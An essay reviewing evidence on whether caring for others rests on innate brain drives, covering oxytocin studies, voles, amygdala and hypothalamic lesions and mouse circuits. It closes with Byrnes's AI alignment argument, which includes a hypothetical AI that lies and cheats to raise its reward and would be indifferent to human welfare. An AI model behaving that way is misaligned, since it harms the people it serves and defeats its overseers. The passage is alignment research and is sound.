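The largest reported effect on trust came from a task with an envelope. Researchers at the Université catholique de Louvain gave 60 men a questionnaire about their sexual practices and fantasies. The men put their answers in an envelope, which they could leave open, seal, or seal and tape. The researchers scored these choices 3, 2 and 1, so higher scores meant more trust. Men who had taken oxytocin averaged 2.53 and the others 1.23. Psychologists often express such a gap in standard deviations, a measure known as d:

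d = (2.53 − 1.23) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 2.3

By convention, 0.8 is already a large effect. The effect of oxytocin was so large that the team planned to use the envelope in later experiments to check that the spray was working. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports almost no difference between the oxytocin and placebo groups in two later experiments. In one, 95 men had to write about the experimenters' flaws, and the oxytocin group averaged 2.13 and the placebo group 2.19. In the other, 61 men answered the original sexual questions, and the averages were 2.06 and 2.14.

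Lane and colleagues suggest that the experimenter may have caused the original result. He knew which men were getting oxytocin and could have unintentionally treated them differently. In the two later experiments, he didn't know. The experiment with 61 men also tested compassion, which is closer to caring about others than what the envelope test measured, and oxytocin had no effect on it.

The evidence from the trust game is little stronger. Lane and colleagues cite a 2015 review by Nave and colleagues, who combined seven studies and found an average d of 0.08, with a plausible range from −0.12 to 0.28. Six of the studies had tried to replicate the 2005 result and failed, but a difference in procedure might matter. The Zurich students had sat together for five minutes before the game and could chat, while investors and trustees in the later studies had no contact.

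Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher on the 2005 paper, then joined a much larger replication, and the team registered its methods and analyses in advance. Some participants had brief contact beforehand and others had none. Among participants who had contact, as those in the original study had, oxytocin made no difference to trust. In *Oxytocin and Trust*, their account of the work, Declerck, Boone and colleagues say that oxytocin does not increase trust across all people and situations.

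They did notice one exception, which was that among participants who had no contact, oxytocin seemed to increase trust among those who were not very trusting. Nobody had predicted this, and if researchers divide their participants in enough ways, some group will usually show an effect by chance. So the team tested it again. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* describes the result, which appeared in August 2026. The researchers recruited 359 men with low scores on a trust questionnaire and registered their prediction beforehand. The men who took oxytocin entrusted about 15 per cent more money to a stranger than those who took the placebo.

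*Oxytocin increases trust in humans with a low disposition to trust* (Vogt, Bengart and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same study, combined the new data with data from 219 earlier low-trusting participants and found that oxytocin increased trust by 16.9 per cent. The new data alone are better evidence, since the earlier participants' results had suggested the effect in the first place. Oddly, the effect was no stronger in the most distrustful men than in those who only just qualified. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the study that suggested the effect, so a replication by another group would be very useful.

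Kurokawa, Kinari and colleagues (2021), in *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits*, had already found results close to the 2005 figures among students in Osaka. Of the 48 investors on oxytocin, 42 per cent always sent everything, against 23 per cent of the 48 on placebo. That difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests, and the difference in the average amount sent was not significant even before correction. Trustees on oxytocin again returned no more than those on placebo.

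Oxytocin now looks more likely than not to have a modest effect on how much money wary men send as investors. But that would not show that it makes them care more about others. Fehr suggests that oxytocin may make people expect more cooperation or fear being cheated less, and either change would lead even a completely selfish investor to send more money.

Direct tests of generosity are scarcer. Leng and colleagues mention a well-known 2007 study, *Oxytocin increases generosity in humans*, and a critique of it that found dramatic interpretations and unorthodox statistics. They also describe an experiment in which rhesus macaques inhaled oxytocin and then chose who would get a reward. For the first two hours, the monkeys were more inclined to reward themselves than another monkey. In the next two hours, they more often rewarded another monkey when the alternative was to reward nobody. That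 choice involves no sacrifice, like the free giving in Sturm and colleagues' Giving Game.

### How much gets into the brain?

Researchers use a nasal spray because they can't inject volunteers' brains, and most of the spray never gets there. Leng and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.002 per cent of a nasal dose reaches the fluid around the brain. The usual human dose is about 40 micrograms, or 40,000 nanograms:

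40,000 × 0.00002 = 0.8 nanograms

One nanogram of oxytocin was enough to restore memory for familiar animals in mice bred without the hormone. But the researchers injected it directly into the mice's brains, and a human brain weighs roughly 3,000 times as much as a mouse's.

The timing is also a problem. In the only human study of this kind that Leng and colleagues found, oxytocin in the cerebrospinal fluid had not risen 45 or 60 minutes after the usual dose. At 75 minutes it was 64 per cent higher than after placebo, but that figure comes from only three people. The Zurich students started playing at 50 minutes, before that study detected any rise.

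Some oxytocin may reach the brain by another route. Researchers gave macaques a large nasal dose of chemically labeled oxytocin and found it in the brainstems of both animals they examined, but not in the amygdala of either. If innate drives arise partly in the brainstem, a little oxytocin there might affect them, but nobody has shown that this amount is enough.

The spray also raises oxytocin in the blood far above its natural level, and many organs have receptors for it, so a volunteer might behave differently because of oxytocin's effects outside the brain. When researchers compared the spray with an injection into a vein, both reduced activity in the amygdala, although their effects elsewhere in the brain were not identical.

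Oxytocin also seems to reduce anxiety, and a less anxious person might trust strangers more without caring about them more. Kosfeld and colleagues found no change in how calm their volunteers said they felt, which is some evidence against this explanation of the trust game results. Leng and colleagues describe another experiment in which volunteers learned to expect an electric shock when they saw either a face or something that wasn't social. Oxytocin helped them lose the fear once the shocks stopped, about equally in both cases. The learning account predicts this kind of general effect on learning.

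### Why so many positive results?

Many studies report effects even though so little of the spray appears to reach the brain. Leng and colleagues think small samples and selective reporting explain much of this. A small study reaches statistical significance only if it measures a large effect, so when the true effect is small, significant results from small studies exaggerate it. Researchers are also less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

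Some researchers also describe their findings in ways that make the evidence look stronger than it is. In a famous 2007 experiment, 30 volunteers looked at 36 photographs and chose the word that best described each person's state of mind. They got about 27 right after oxytocin and 26 after placebo, a difference that was again significant only in a one-sided test. A later study with 80 people found no overall effect, but its abstract highlighted a small advantage in the first of two sessions. In another study, people did worse on oxytocin, and the researchers took this as a sign that its effects are complex. Leng and colleagues suspect that researchers are reluctant to contradict a highly cited paper.

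Oxytocin may have different effects on different people. One theory is that it makes social cues more noticeable, and another is that it affects cooperation within groups and conflict between them. These theories try to explain why the results vary, but some of the results are probably false, and a theory flexible enough to fit all of them would also fit random noise.

Studies that measure oxytocin in blood instead of giving it as a spray can also be unreliable. Blood contains large proteins that interfere with the usual test, and laboratories that don't remove them first get readings around a hundred times too high. Of the 20 most influential papers that Leng and colleagues checked, ten had not removed the proteins and reported averages of 198 to 475 picograms per millilitre, while five that had removed them reported 1.6 to 11. Dai and colleagues' figures for Williams syndrome were also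 in the hundreds, which is another reason to be careful with them.

Researchers have also looked for a link between empathy and a common variant of the oxytocin receptor gene. Early studies found one, but researchers who combined studies covering more than 8,000 participants found none.

### Voles without the receptor

In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) bred voles with no working oxytocin receptor and found that they still bonded. This was a shock because the animal research had always seemed firmer than the human research, since researchers can put oxytocin directly into an animal's brain or block its effects there.

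The researchers used the gene-editing method CRISPR to break the receptor gene in three different ways, creating three lines of voles. A radioactive substance that normally sticks to the receptor didn't stick anywhere in these voles' brains. Each vole lived for a week with a normal vole of the opposite sex, and could then choose between this partner and a stranger, both tethered.

In all three lines, males and females spent more time huddling with their partners than with strangers. They also attacked strangers more than partners, except for males in one line, which showed no reliable difference. In the two lines tested as parents, both sexes looked after their pups normally. But mothers without the receptor had trouble feeding their pups. They raised fewer pups, which weighed less at weaning.

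These results seem to contradict decades of experiments in which blocking the receptor in adult voles prevented bonding. One explanation is that if an animal never has the receptor, its brain may develop another way to form bonds, while a drug given to an adult leaves no time for that. Larry Young, who did some of the early vole research, favoured this view in The Transmitter's *‘Mind-blowing’ study upends conventional wisdom on oxytocin*. He compared normal voles to an orchestra that would struggle without its usual conductor, and the edited voles to a street band that never had one. Berendzen and colleagues looked for extra oxytocin or vasopressin in the edited voles and found none, but the brain could have compensated in other ways.

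Alternatively, the older drugs may have been less precise than researchers believed. If they also blocked something other than the oxytocin receptor, voles may need that other thing to bond. This is unlikely to be the full explanation, because using a virus to reduce levels of the receptor in part of the brain also interfered with bonding.

The third possibility is redundancy: normal voles already have more than one system for bonding. Oxytocin can also act through one of the receptors for vasopressin, so losing the oxytocin receptor alone might not matter much. Berendzen and colleagues suggest breeding voles without that vasopressin receptor, or without both receptors. If only the voles missing both failed to bond, redundancy would be the best explanation. Removing the oxytocin receptor from selected parts of the brain in adult voles would be a better test of compensation.

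Compensation seems the most likely of the three, perhaps along with some redundancy, because it allows both the old and the new experiments to be right. Voles manage better without the oxytocin receptor if they never had it, whereas people who lost the vmPFC in childhood seemed to end up caring less than people who lost it as adults. This may be because an innate bonding system can develop in several ways, while the cortex that learns values is harder to replace.

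The experiment shows only that prairie voles can bond without this one receptor, not that bonding is learned. Prairie voles form pairs and many closely related species don't, which suggests that genes contribute a great deal.

### Can oxytocin bring concern back?

People with frontotemporal dementia have lost the concern for others they once had, so they are an obvious group to treat with oxytocin. The largest trial, FOXY, took place at 11 clinics in Canada and the United States. According to EMJ's *Intranasal Oxytocin Shows Promise for Apathy in Frontotemporal Dementia*, 60 patients first tried the spray every day, every second day or every third day. Every third day looked most promising, so another 34 patients joined to test that schedule. Patients took oxytocin for six weeks and a placebo for another six, in random order, with a six-week break in between.

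Taking oxytocin every third day lowered apathy by 1.32 points more than placebo on a carer-rated scale that goes up to 12. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 2.43. In a report from Western University (2025), where the trial's lead researchers work, Elizabeth Finger describes the effect as "in the range of mild improvement". Some carers noticed that patients had started phoning relatives or making coffee for their spouses.

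Making coffee for a spouse is prosocial behaviour, but the trial's main outcome was apathy, and a patient who becomes more active in general will do more for others too. To show that concern had returned, researchers would also need a comparable measure of what patients did for themselves.

A smaller trial in Bologna came closer to measuring concern. *Oxytocin reduces anger bias, harm-intention recognition, and self-focus* (2026) describes 20 people with bvFTD who took oxytocin in one week and a placebo in another. They watched scenes of people getting hurt, adapted from Baez and colleagues' experiment, and rated how sad they felt for the victim. Answers to this question had shown a loss of concern in the earlier study. Oxytocin did not reliably change the answers. It also made patients worse at telling deliberate harm from accidents, with 61 per cent correct compared with 71 per cent on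 placebo.

The reports from home were better. Carers of 11 patients noticed changes after oxytocin, compared with two after the placebo, and they could not reliably tell which was which. Six described more social or affectionate behaviour, seven described more awareness or involvement in everyday activities, including reading, writing and housework, and two said the patient was less eager for food. As with the FOXY results, this looks more like a general increase in engagement than a return of compassion. But with only 20 patients, the trial could have missed a small change in concern for others.

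The evidence from autism is clearer and less encouraging. Leng and colleagues describe a trial by Sikich and colleagues (2021), who gave 250 autistic children and adolescents either oxytocin or a placebo every day for 24 weeks. Oxytocin had no benefit on any measure of social or cognitive functioning. A trial with 106 patients, designed to replicate a promising small study, also found no effect on the main symptoms of autism.

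Autistic people don't generally lack concern for others, so these trials can't show whether oxytocin increases it. But they are evidence against the idea that regular doses improve social life in general. Young points out that no evidence shows autistic people are born without oxytocin receptors, so the vole experiment doesn't explain why the trials failed.

### Not a switch

A dose of oxytocin doesn't reliably make people more generous or compassionate, and voles can form bonds without the oxytocin receptor. These findings count against the simplest form of the drive account, in which one chemical makes people kind.

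Byrnes's version of the drive account is harder to refute with these studies, because nearly all the human experiments involved strangers rather than friends. In the simplified formula for his circuit, arousal multiplies the friend-or-enemy setting. Suppose oxytocin raised arousal from 1 to 1.5. A friend's misery would then produce a reward of −0.6 instead of −0.4, giving the person more reason to help. But if the setting for an anonymous stranger is 0, the reward stays at 0 however much oxytocin the person takes. Oxytocin would have to change the setting itself to make people care about strangers, and there is little evidence from the trust games that it does.

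On the mixed account, oxytocin should make other people more noticeable or rewarding, and its effects on helping should depend on a person's history. An experiment on male mice offers some support for the first prediction. Leng and colleagues describe neurons that run from the hypothalamus to a region full of dopamine neurons and become more active when an unfamiliar young mouse appears. When researchers switched these neurons on artificially, the mice came to prefer the place where this had happened. Switching the neurons on during contact made the mice spend longer with the young mouse. Such an innate signal could train a general learning system to value company. But the neurons also branch to other parts of the brain, so the researchers may have switched on more than they intended.

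*Oxytocin has opposite effects on men’s generosity depending on their childhood experiences* (Dolan, 2026) provides a hint of the second part in people. In this study, a dose of oxytocin increased donations among men who had suffered more adversity as children. Many such subgroup findings have failed to replicate, so this one needs repeating before anyone builds on it.

The evidence best fits an innate social system with several parts, in which oxytocin adjusts how strongly an animal responds to others and something else can take over if oxytocin is missing from the start. Both the drive account and the mixed account are compatible with this. The learning account can explain the general effects on anxiety and engagement, but it has more trouble explaining why virgin rats start mothering after an oxytocin injection.

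Nasal spray studies can only show what extra oxytocin does in people who already make it. People with tumours in the hypothalamus may have too little oxytocin, though they usually have other deficits as well.

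## What happens when deeper brain structures are damaged?

Seeing whether people still care about others after losing an innate drive would test the drive account better than giving them oxytocin. Patients with vmPFC damage can't provide that test because their lesions are mainly in the cortex, while Byrnes places the innate drives in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Frontotemporal dementia does damage those structures, but it also destroys so much cortex that it is hard to tell which loss matters.

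Researchers have also studied people with amygdala damage and people with tumours around the hypothalamus. Only the tumour patients have damage where Byrnes expects the drives to be, but their results are much harder to interpret.

### Generosity without the basolateral amygdala

Urbach-Wiethe disease is a genetic condition that scars the vocal cords and can fill parts of the amygdala with calcium. Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf's *How does our brain regulate generosity?* reports fewer than 150 known cases worldwide. A cluster of patients lives in Namaqualand, in north-west South Africa. Nautilus' *How Your Brain Decides What Matters* (2026) describes how the neuroscientist Jack van Honk excluded people with other problems, such as alcoholism, and was left with a handful of women. Their damage is in the basolateral amygdala, which helps rats weigh consequences. The damage spares the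 central-medial amygdala, which is more closely tied to quick defensive reactions such as freezing.

Kalenscher, Lüpken and colleagues (2025), in *Steeper social discounting after human basolateral amygdala damage*, compared five of these women with 16 healthy people from similar backgrounds. Each participant chose eight people, from the person she felt closest to (distance 1) to a random stranger on the street (distance 100), and decided how much of a sum of money to share with each. Psychologists often describe how generosity falls with distance like this:

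amount given = A ÷ (1 + k × distance)

A is the amount someone would give at a social distance of zero, and k sets how quickly that amount falls as social distance increases. In an invented example, a woman with an A of £10 and a k of 0.01 gives her closest friend £9.90 and a stranger £5. If her k is 0.05 instead, she gives the friend only slightly less, £9.52, but the stranger much less, £1.67.

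The women with amygdala damage gave less overall, and their generosity fell more steeply with social distance. They were about as generous as healthy people to those closest to them, except for one of the five, who gave little even to her closest friend, which corresponds to a low A. Differences in empathy, personality or number of friends did not explain the results.

Earlier research had suggested the opposite. Van Honk, Eisenegger and colleagues (2013), in *Generous economic investments after basolateral amygdala damage*, studied only three patients with this damage, but found that they invested nearly twice as much in strangers in a trust game as healthy people did. The patients took normal risks when no other person was involved, and they didn't expect more money back.

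In Scientific American's *How a Tiny Brain Region Guides Generosity*, Kalenscher tries to reconcile the two results. He thinks the basolateral amygdala helps people weigh their own interests against other people's in a particular situation, and that without it they fall back on simple rules, perhaps formed in childhood. In a trust game, the rule might be that people are trustworthy. When sharing money, it might be to keep it unless the other person is someone very close to them. His explanation is plausible, but it needs a different rule for each game, and he chose the rules after seeing the results. It also fits poorly with the 2013 finding that the patients did not see strangers as more trustworthy than other people did.

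### Failing to learn from being cheated

There is better evidence that these women don't adjust to how others treat them. In *The human basolateral amygdala is indispensable for social experiential learning* (2019), Rosenberger, Eisenegger and colleagues had five of them and 17 healthy people play 52 rounds of a trust game with two partners. Participants could invest up to ten units in each round. One partner always returned at least the amount invested, and the other never returned more than that amount.

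| | Average invested in the generous partner | Average invested in the selfish partner | Change per round, generous partner | Change per round, selfish partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 7.5 | 4.1 | +0.07 | −0.13 |
| Amygdala damage | 5.3 | 5.2 | +0.04 | 0.00 |

Rosenberger and colleagues conclude that the patients learned from neither good nor bad treatment. But the patients' investments in the generous partner rose more than half as fast as healthy people's, and with five patients this rate is hard to distinguish from a normal one. About four-fifths of the difference in learning between the patients and healthy people comes from the selfish partner, in whom the patients kept investing.

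The patients had similar trouble in a raffle with the same odds and payouts as the trust game but no partner. They learned to buy more tickets for the winning box, but their purchases for the losing box also rose, from 4.6 tickets to 7.6, while healthy people cut theirs from 7.7 to 2.2. So the damage may mainly disrupt learning from losses, including the loss from being cheated.

At the end of the trust game, the patients rated their trust in the generous partner at 63 out of 100 and in the selfish one at 35. These ratings varied a lot, but they suggest that the patients had some idea who was cheating them but didn't act on it. They resemble the patients with frontotemporal dementia who could say that what they were doing was inappropriate.

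A newer experiment makes it less likely that these women have stopped caring about strangers. Nautilus reports that from November 2025, Kalenscher and van Honk had them squeeze a handle to earn money for other people, ranging from loved ones to strangers, without giving up any of their own. Most people squeeze much harder for someone they love, but the women with amygdala damage squeezed as hard for strangers as for loved ones. They seem to favor loved ones over strangers only when their own money is at stake. However, someone who squeezes hard whenever an experimenter asks would produce the same result, so it would help to know how hard the women squeeze for themselves.

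Van Honk, Terburg and colleagues (2022), in *Breakdown of utilitarian moral judgement after basolateral amygdala damage*, found that people with amygdala damage refused to sacrifice one person even to save thousands. Some of the women explained that causing harm "hurts too much". The group's answers to moral dilemmas were almost the reverse of those from patients with vmPFC damage, who were unusually willing to smother a baby to save a number of people. The psychologist Elizabeth Phelps, who was not involved in the research, told Knowable Magazine that she found the overall theory intriguing but was not entirely convinced.

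A larger study, *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026), found no sign that amygdala damage makes people avoid others' feelings. Scheffer, Reber and colleagues tested 21 patients with damage to one amygdala, 22 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 24 healthy people. In one task, participants chose 40 times between focusing on the feelings of a child in a photograph and describing the child's appearance. The patients with amygdala damage chose feelings 43 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for the other patients and 52 per cent for healthy people, and the groups did not differ reliably. But each patient with amygdala damage still had one healthy amygdala, and the task did not involve helping anyone.

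Scheffer and colleagues also report that SM, an American woman whose amygdala is damaged on both sides, gave her only winter coat to a freezing stranger while she was living in poverty. One story can't show that the damage made her generous, but it does show that someone with this damage can make a large sacrifice for a stranger.

These findings fit Byrnes's account reasonably well, since he counts the amygdala as part of the learning subsystem. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he describes its basolateral part as resembling cortex. If the amygdala helps people learn whom to favour and when to stop, damage to it should distort their choices without removing their concern for others. The learning account explains the same results equally well, because concern that people have already learned could be stored elsewhere.

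### Tumours beside the hypothalamus

The nearest thing to a human test of the drive account comes from people with craniopharyngioma, a benign tumour that grows near the pituitary gland and often damages the hypothalamus. According to *The oxytocin system in patients with craniopharyngioma*, 0.5 to 2 people per million develop one each year, and 30 to 50 per cent of cases appear in childhood or adolescence.

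Relatives of some patients in a German registry complained that the patients had become less empathic. *Social Cognition in Patients With Hypothalamic-Pituitary Tumors* (Özyurt, Mehren and colleagues, 2020) followed up on these complaints by testing 22 patients with hypothalamic damage and 34 healthy people, although not everyone took every test. Participants listened to actors expressing emotions in nonsense sentences, judged which of two faces looked more trustworthy, and watched a film about four people meeting for dinner. The film stopped 46 times for questions about what the characters were thinking, feeling or planning.

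| Typical score | Hypothalamic damage | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised the kind of emotion in a voice | 52% | 60% |
| Picked the more trustworthy face | 77% | 83% |
| Missed or oversimplified what a character had in mind | 7 times | 3 times |

The difference for faces was not reliable, but the other two were. Patients with more extensive damage to the hypothalamus made more of the mistakes about the film, with a correlation of 0.74. Oxytocin levels in saliva were about normal and were not clearly related to any of the scores.

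These tests measure whether people understand others, not whether they care about them. The relatives' complaints are more relevant to caring, but relatives may call a patient unempathic because he no longer notices when they are upset, even if he still cares.

We also cannot be confident that damage to the hypothalamus caused the mistakes. Surgeons usually reach these tumours through or under the frontal lobes, and 13 of the 24 patients with scan records had lasting abnormalities there. Twelve of the 29 patients in the full study had received radiotherapy, and those patients were worse at recognising emotions in voices. At least seven had hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid that can damage nearby tissue, and all seven had hypothalamic damage. In an earlier study, the same laboratory found that such patients had less tissue in the amygdala, the anterior cingulate cortex, the lower striatum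 and the medial prefrontal cortex. These are many of the regions researchers already suspect are involved when patients lose concern for others.

Özyurt and colleagues planned to compare patients whose hypothalamus was damaged with patients who had the same kind of tumour but no hypothalamic damage. This would have dealt with many of the confounds, but only four or five patients without hypothalamic damage took each test. They scored much like healthy people, which weakly supports the idea that the hypothalamus matters.

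Growing up with the illness causes further problems. Many patients become severely obese because the hypothalamus no longer regulates their weight, and many depend on replacement hormones. A child who is often ill, tired and self-conscious about her weight may have fewer friends to learn from. *Prevalence of Neurobehavioral, Social, and Emotional Dysfunction in Patients*, a 2013 review of childhood cases, describes withdrawal, outbursts, aggression, anxiety and depression, and reports that these problems seem more common than after other benign brain tumours. Yet *Quality of life, morbidity, mortality, and long-term prognosis after craniopharyngioma*, a 2026 review, reports that most childhood patients function satisfactorily, while up to half have significant impairments. If damage to the hypothalamus regularly abolished concern for others, families and doctors should have noticed a more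 uniform change across patients.

Adults who develop the tumour have had years to learn to care about others, but researchers know even less about them. Daughters surveyed 25 people in Britain for *The psychological impact of adult-onset craniopharyngioma* (2026). Low mood had affected 88 per cent, 68 per cent said their relationship with their partner had changed, and 48 per cent saw their friends less. People who are depressed or exhausted may see less of their friends but care about them just as much. The survey didn't ask about willingness to help, and 21 of the 25 had had surgery.

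A 2026 clinical review, *Approach to the patient with acquired hypothalamic syndrome*, lists proposed criteria for the behavioural problems that follow hypothalamic damage. The criteria include obsessive behaviour, hoarding and rage, but not loss of concern for others. This omission is only weak evidence that concern survives, because much of the research behind the review is on Prader-Willi syndrome, a genetic condition present from birth.

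### Mice that need company

In mice, researchers can switch specific cells in the hypothalamus on and off. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) report that separating adult sisters for up to five days made them seek much more contact when they met again. The effect grew with the length of separation, and an hour together was enough to satisfy them. This resembles hunger, which grows without food and fades after a meal.

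The researchers found cells in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, that were active when a mouse was alone but not when it had company. Activating these cells with light made mice that already had company seek more of it. The mice also avoided the chamber where the researchers activated the cells, so the activity seems to be unpleasant. Silencing the cells made isolated mice less eager for contact when they were reunited with another mouse.

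Byrnes had guessed that his "thinking of a conspecific" signal might come from this part of the hypothalamus. The cells that Liu and colleagues activated can't be its source, because they are most active when a mouse is alone. Nearby cells became active when the sisters met again, but they responded far less to a strange female or a pup, so they don't seem to signal the presence of other mice in general either.

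Another laboratory studied preoptic cells that became active when isolated female mice met another female. *Short-term social isolation acts on hypothalamic neurons to promote social behavior* (2025) describes what happened when researchers silenced the cells temporarily, killed them, or activated them in mice that hadn't been isolated:

| Treatment | Investigating the other mouse | Ultrasonic calls | Mounting |
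|---|---|---|---|
| Silenced | Less | Less | Less |
| Killed | No decrease | No decrease | Less |
| Activated | More | More | No rise like that after isolation |

Perhaps other cells took over once these were gone, as may have happened in the voles without oxytocin receptors. If human brains can compensate the same way, someone could lose part of the hypothalamus and still want company, even though the lost cells had contributed to that desire.

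### Comforting and reviving

Wanting company is different from wanting someone else to feel better, so studies of comforting bear more directly on the dispute. In *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice*, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied mice that groomed cagemates in pain and licked their injuries. The researchers traced this behavior to vasopressin, which neurons from the hypothalamus release in the central-medial amygdala. The vasopressin excites cells there, and the observing mouse then shares its cagemate's stress and starts to care for the cagemate. The excited cells also act on a region full of dopamine neurons, which makes caring rewarding, so the mouse repeats it.

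This is the most direct evidence here for something like an innate drive to comfort others, because it links the hypothalamus, another animal's distress and a reward for responding to it. The women in Namaqualand also still have the central-medial amygdala. Perhaps this is why causing harm still "hurts too much" for them, though that is speculation. Rosenberger and colleagues know of nobody with damage to that part alone, so researchers can't test the idea by comparing patients.

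Prosocial behavior probably depends on more than the hypothalamus. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis* (2023) describes prairie voles that groom a stressed cagemate even when they didn't see what upset it. When researchers blocked oxytocin receptors in the anterior cingulate cortex, the voles stopped. Nautilus describes an experiment in which rats could get a treat for themselves alone or for themselves and another rat. Healthy rats often prefer that both get one, but rats with damage to the basolateral amygdala showed no preference. Byrnes assigns both regions to learning, and in each experiment, blocking or damaging one of them was enough to stop the animals from acting for another's benefit.

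Mice also try to revive each other. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (2025) describes mice that pulled on the tongue of an anaesthetised cagemate, which woke it sooner. Silencing the pathway from the anaesthetised mouse's tongue to its brainstem removed this effect. In the helping mouse, pulling depended on a pathway from the thalamus to the striatum, rather than one from the hypothalamus.

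A mouse that pulls another's tongue may not be trying to help. *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* (2025) criticises a similar study, in which oxytocin neurons in the hypothalamus became active when a mouse saw an anaesthetised one through a wire mesh. Oxytocin acting on the amygdala makes mice approach and investigate. A mouse investigating a companion that is lying on its back will soon reach its mouth and eyes, so what looks like first aid could be curiosity.

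Rats that free trapped companions raise the same problem. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues note in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* (2026) that such an animal may want to stop an alarming signal or prepare for a threat to itself. Geng and colleagues' mice may also have groomed their cagemates partly to calm themselves, since they shared their cagemates' stress and both animals became calmer afterwards.

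### From a cagemate to a stranger

Even if a mouse does want its cagemate to feel better, that is very different from a person working to help a stranger. The mice in these experiments could touch, smell or see the animal they responded to, and they usually knew it. Liu and colleagues found that isolation made mice less interested than usual in new companions. By contrast, the vmPFC patients who squeezed a handle for a stranger had seen only that person's gloved hand.

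I think the mouse experiments make it likely that mammals have innate social rewards. People probably share some of them, since the hypothalamus is an old part of the brain that does similar jobs across mammals. This counts against a learning account in which nothing social is innate, but it doesn't refute a milder version in which people innately want company but learn to want good things for others. The need for company that Liu and colleagues describe is also the kind of crude reward that the mixed account requires. A child who finds company rewarding has a reason to keep her friends happy, and could come to value their happiness.

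Geng and colleagues' circuit supports the drive account more because it responds to distress. But experience also affects comforting. *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice* (2026) cites evidence that receiving help can make an individual more likely to help others later. An innate circuit could start the behaviour, and experience could determine who benefits.

### The most useful patient

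The best human test would study an adult with a small lesion on both sides of the hypothalamus, an intact cortex and effective hormone replacement. Ideally, researchers would test him before the damage, a few weeks afterwards and a year later. He would squeeze a handle to earn money for himself, a friend or a stranger, and the researchers would watch how he responded to someone in distress in the same room.

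Because the damage would be sudden, its timing would be more informative than in dementia. If the drive account is right, his concern for his friend should survive at first, since the cortex that stores it is intact. It should then fade because helping her no longer brings any reward, though he should keep working to earn money for himself. If the learning account is right, his concern should last as long as his other learned values do. If he still helped her as much as before after a year, despite losing the part of the hypothalamus that supplied the drive, that would be strong evidence against the drive account.

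Such patients are rare because the hypothalamus is tiny and contains many circuits that keep people alive. Damage extensive enough to remove a social drive would often disrupt hunger, body temperature or sleep as well, and someone who is exhausted may squeeze less for everybody. The tumours are also uncommon, with 0.5 to 2 new cases per million people a year, so a country of 60 million would have 30 to 120. Many of those patients would be children or would already have hypothalamic damage before anyone could test them. Surgeons can reach some of the tumours through the nose and avoid the frontal lobes, but only two of the 22 patients whose operations Özyurt and colleagues could classify had this surgery.

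## If caring needs innate drives, what would an AI need?

If the drive account is right, people care about each other because an innate reward makes other people's welfare matter to them. Byrnes thinks this should worry anyone who builds AI. Programmers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning, in which code called the reward function scores what the system does, and the system learns to do whatever scores well. In *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes discusses "brain-like AGI", a future AI that would learn much as a human brain does. If programmers put the wrong code in its reward function, he argues, it will be callously indifferent to human welfare. Even reading every novel ever written and understanding kindness perfectly would not necessarily make it want to be kind.

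The clinical evidence supports one part of this argument, that knowing what is right doesn't guarantee that a person will want to do it. G.K. said that human life was sacred and still went to prison for assault, and some people with frontotemporal dementia kept doing things they knew were inappropriate. But most of these people had damage to the cortex, so the evidence doesn't show that they lacked an innate reward. Evidence from patients also can't show whether an AI would need what people need, since an AI might come to care in a way that no human does.

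A small simulation bears more directly on machines. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes artificial agents in a setting based on an experiment with monkeys that could share food. Each agent learned to keep its own internal state, such as its energy level, in good order. Letting an agent see its partner's internal state did not make it share. It shared only when its own state was tied to its partner's, so that the partner's hunger became partly its own problem. A simplified version would be:

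reward = own gain + coupling × partner's gain

Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving food away is worth −0.3 to an agent and 0.8 to its partner. With a coupling of 0, the agent values sharing at −0.3, however well it understands that its partner is hungry. With a coupling of 0.5, it values sharing at −0.3 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1. Agents unsurprisingly share when they value sharing positively, but the simulation still shows clearly that a learner can have information about another's needs and no reason to act on it.

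### Byrnes's plan

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes imagines that programmers have worked out how the cortex produces intelligence. Their AI is powerful, but it lies and cheats whenever that increases its reward, so they ask him what reward function to write instead.

The human brain also learns from rewards, and many people turn out fairly decent, so *Reward Function Design* treats human social instincts as apparent proof that a reward function need not produce a ruthless power-seeker. Byrnes wants to find out how those instincts work, decide which are worth having, and write something similar into the AI's code. He attempted the first step in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, where he sketched the brain circuit.

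In *Social drives 1* (2025), he then asked what that circuit would do in everyday life. He divided its rewards into four kinds, depending on whether the other person seems to be a friend or an enemy, and on whether that person is thinking about you:

| | Not thinking about you | Thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy reward: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval reward: it feels good when they think well of you and bad when they don't |
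| Enemy | Schadenfreude reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation reward: picking a fight with them feels good |

Byrnes would probably leave the two enemy rewards out of an AI by keeping the friend-or-enemy setting always positive. He thinks an AI could stand up to bullies without spite, because sympathy for the victims and some planning would be enough. His main concern is that an AI that had never felt spite might fail to recognise it in others, because the circuit works by briefly simulating other people's feelings. He says the AI may need a little spite during training, or a workaround that brains don't use.

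### Why sympathy isn't enough

Sympathy reward should make an AI want people to be happy. But it would also give the AI the same incentive people have to escape the pain of a friend's misery by ignoring it, or by deciding that the friend is really fine or deserves it. Byrnes thinks dehumanisation partly works this way. When someone stops seeming like a person, their suffering stops hurting to watch.

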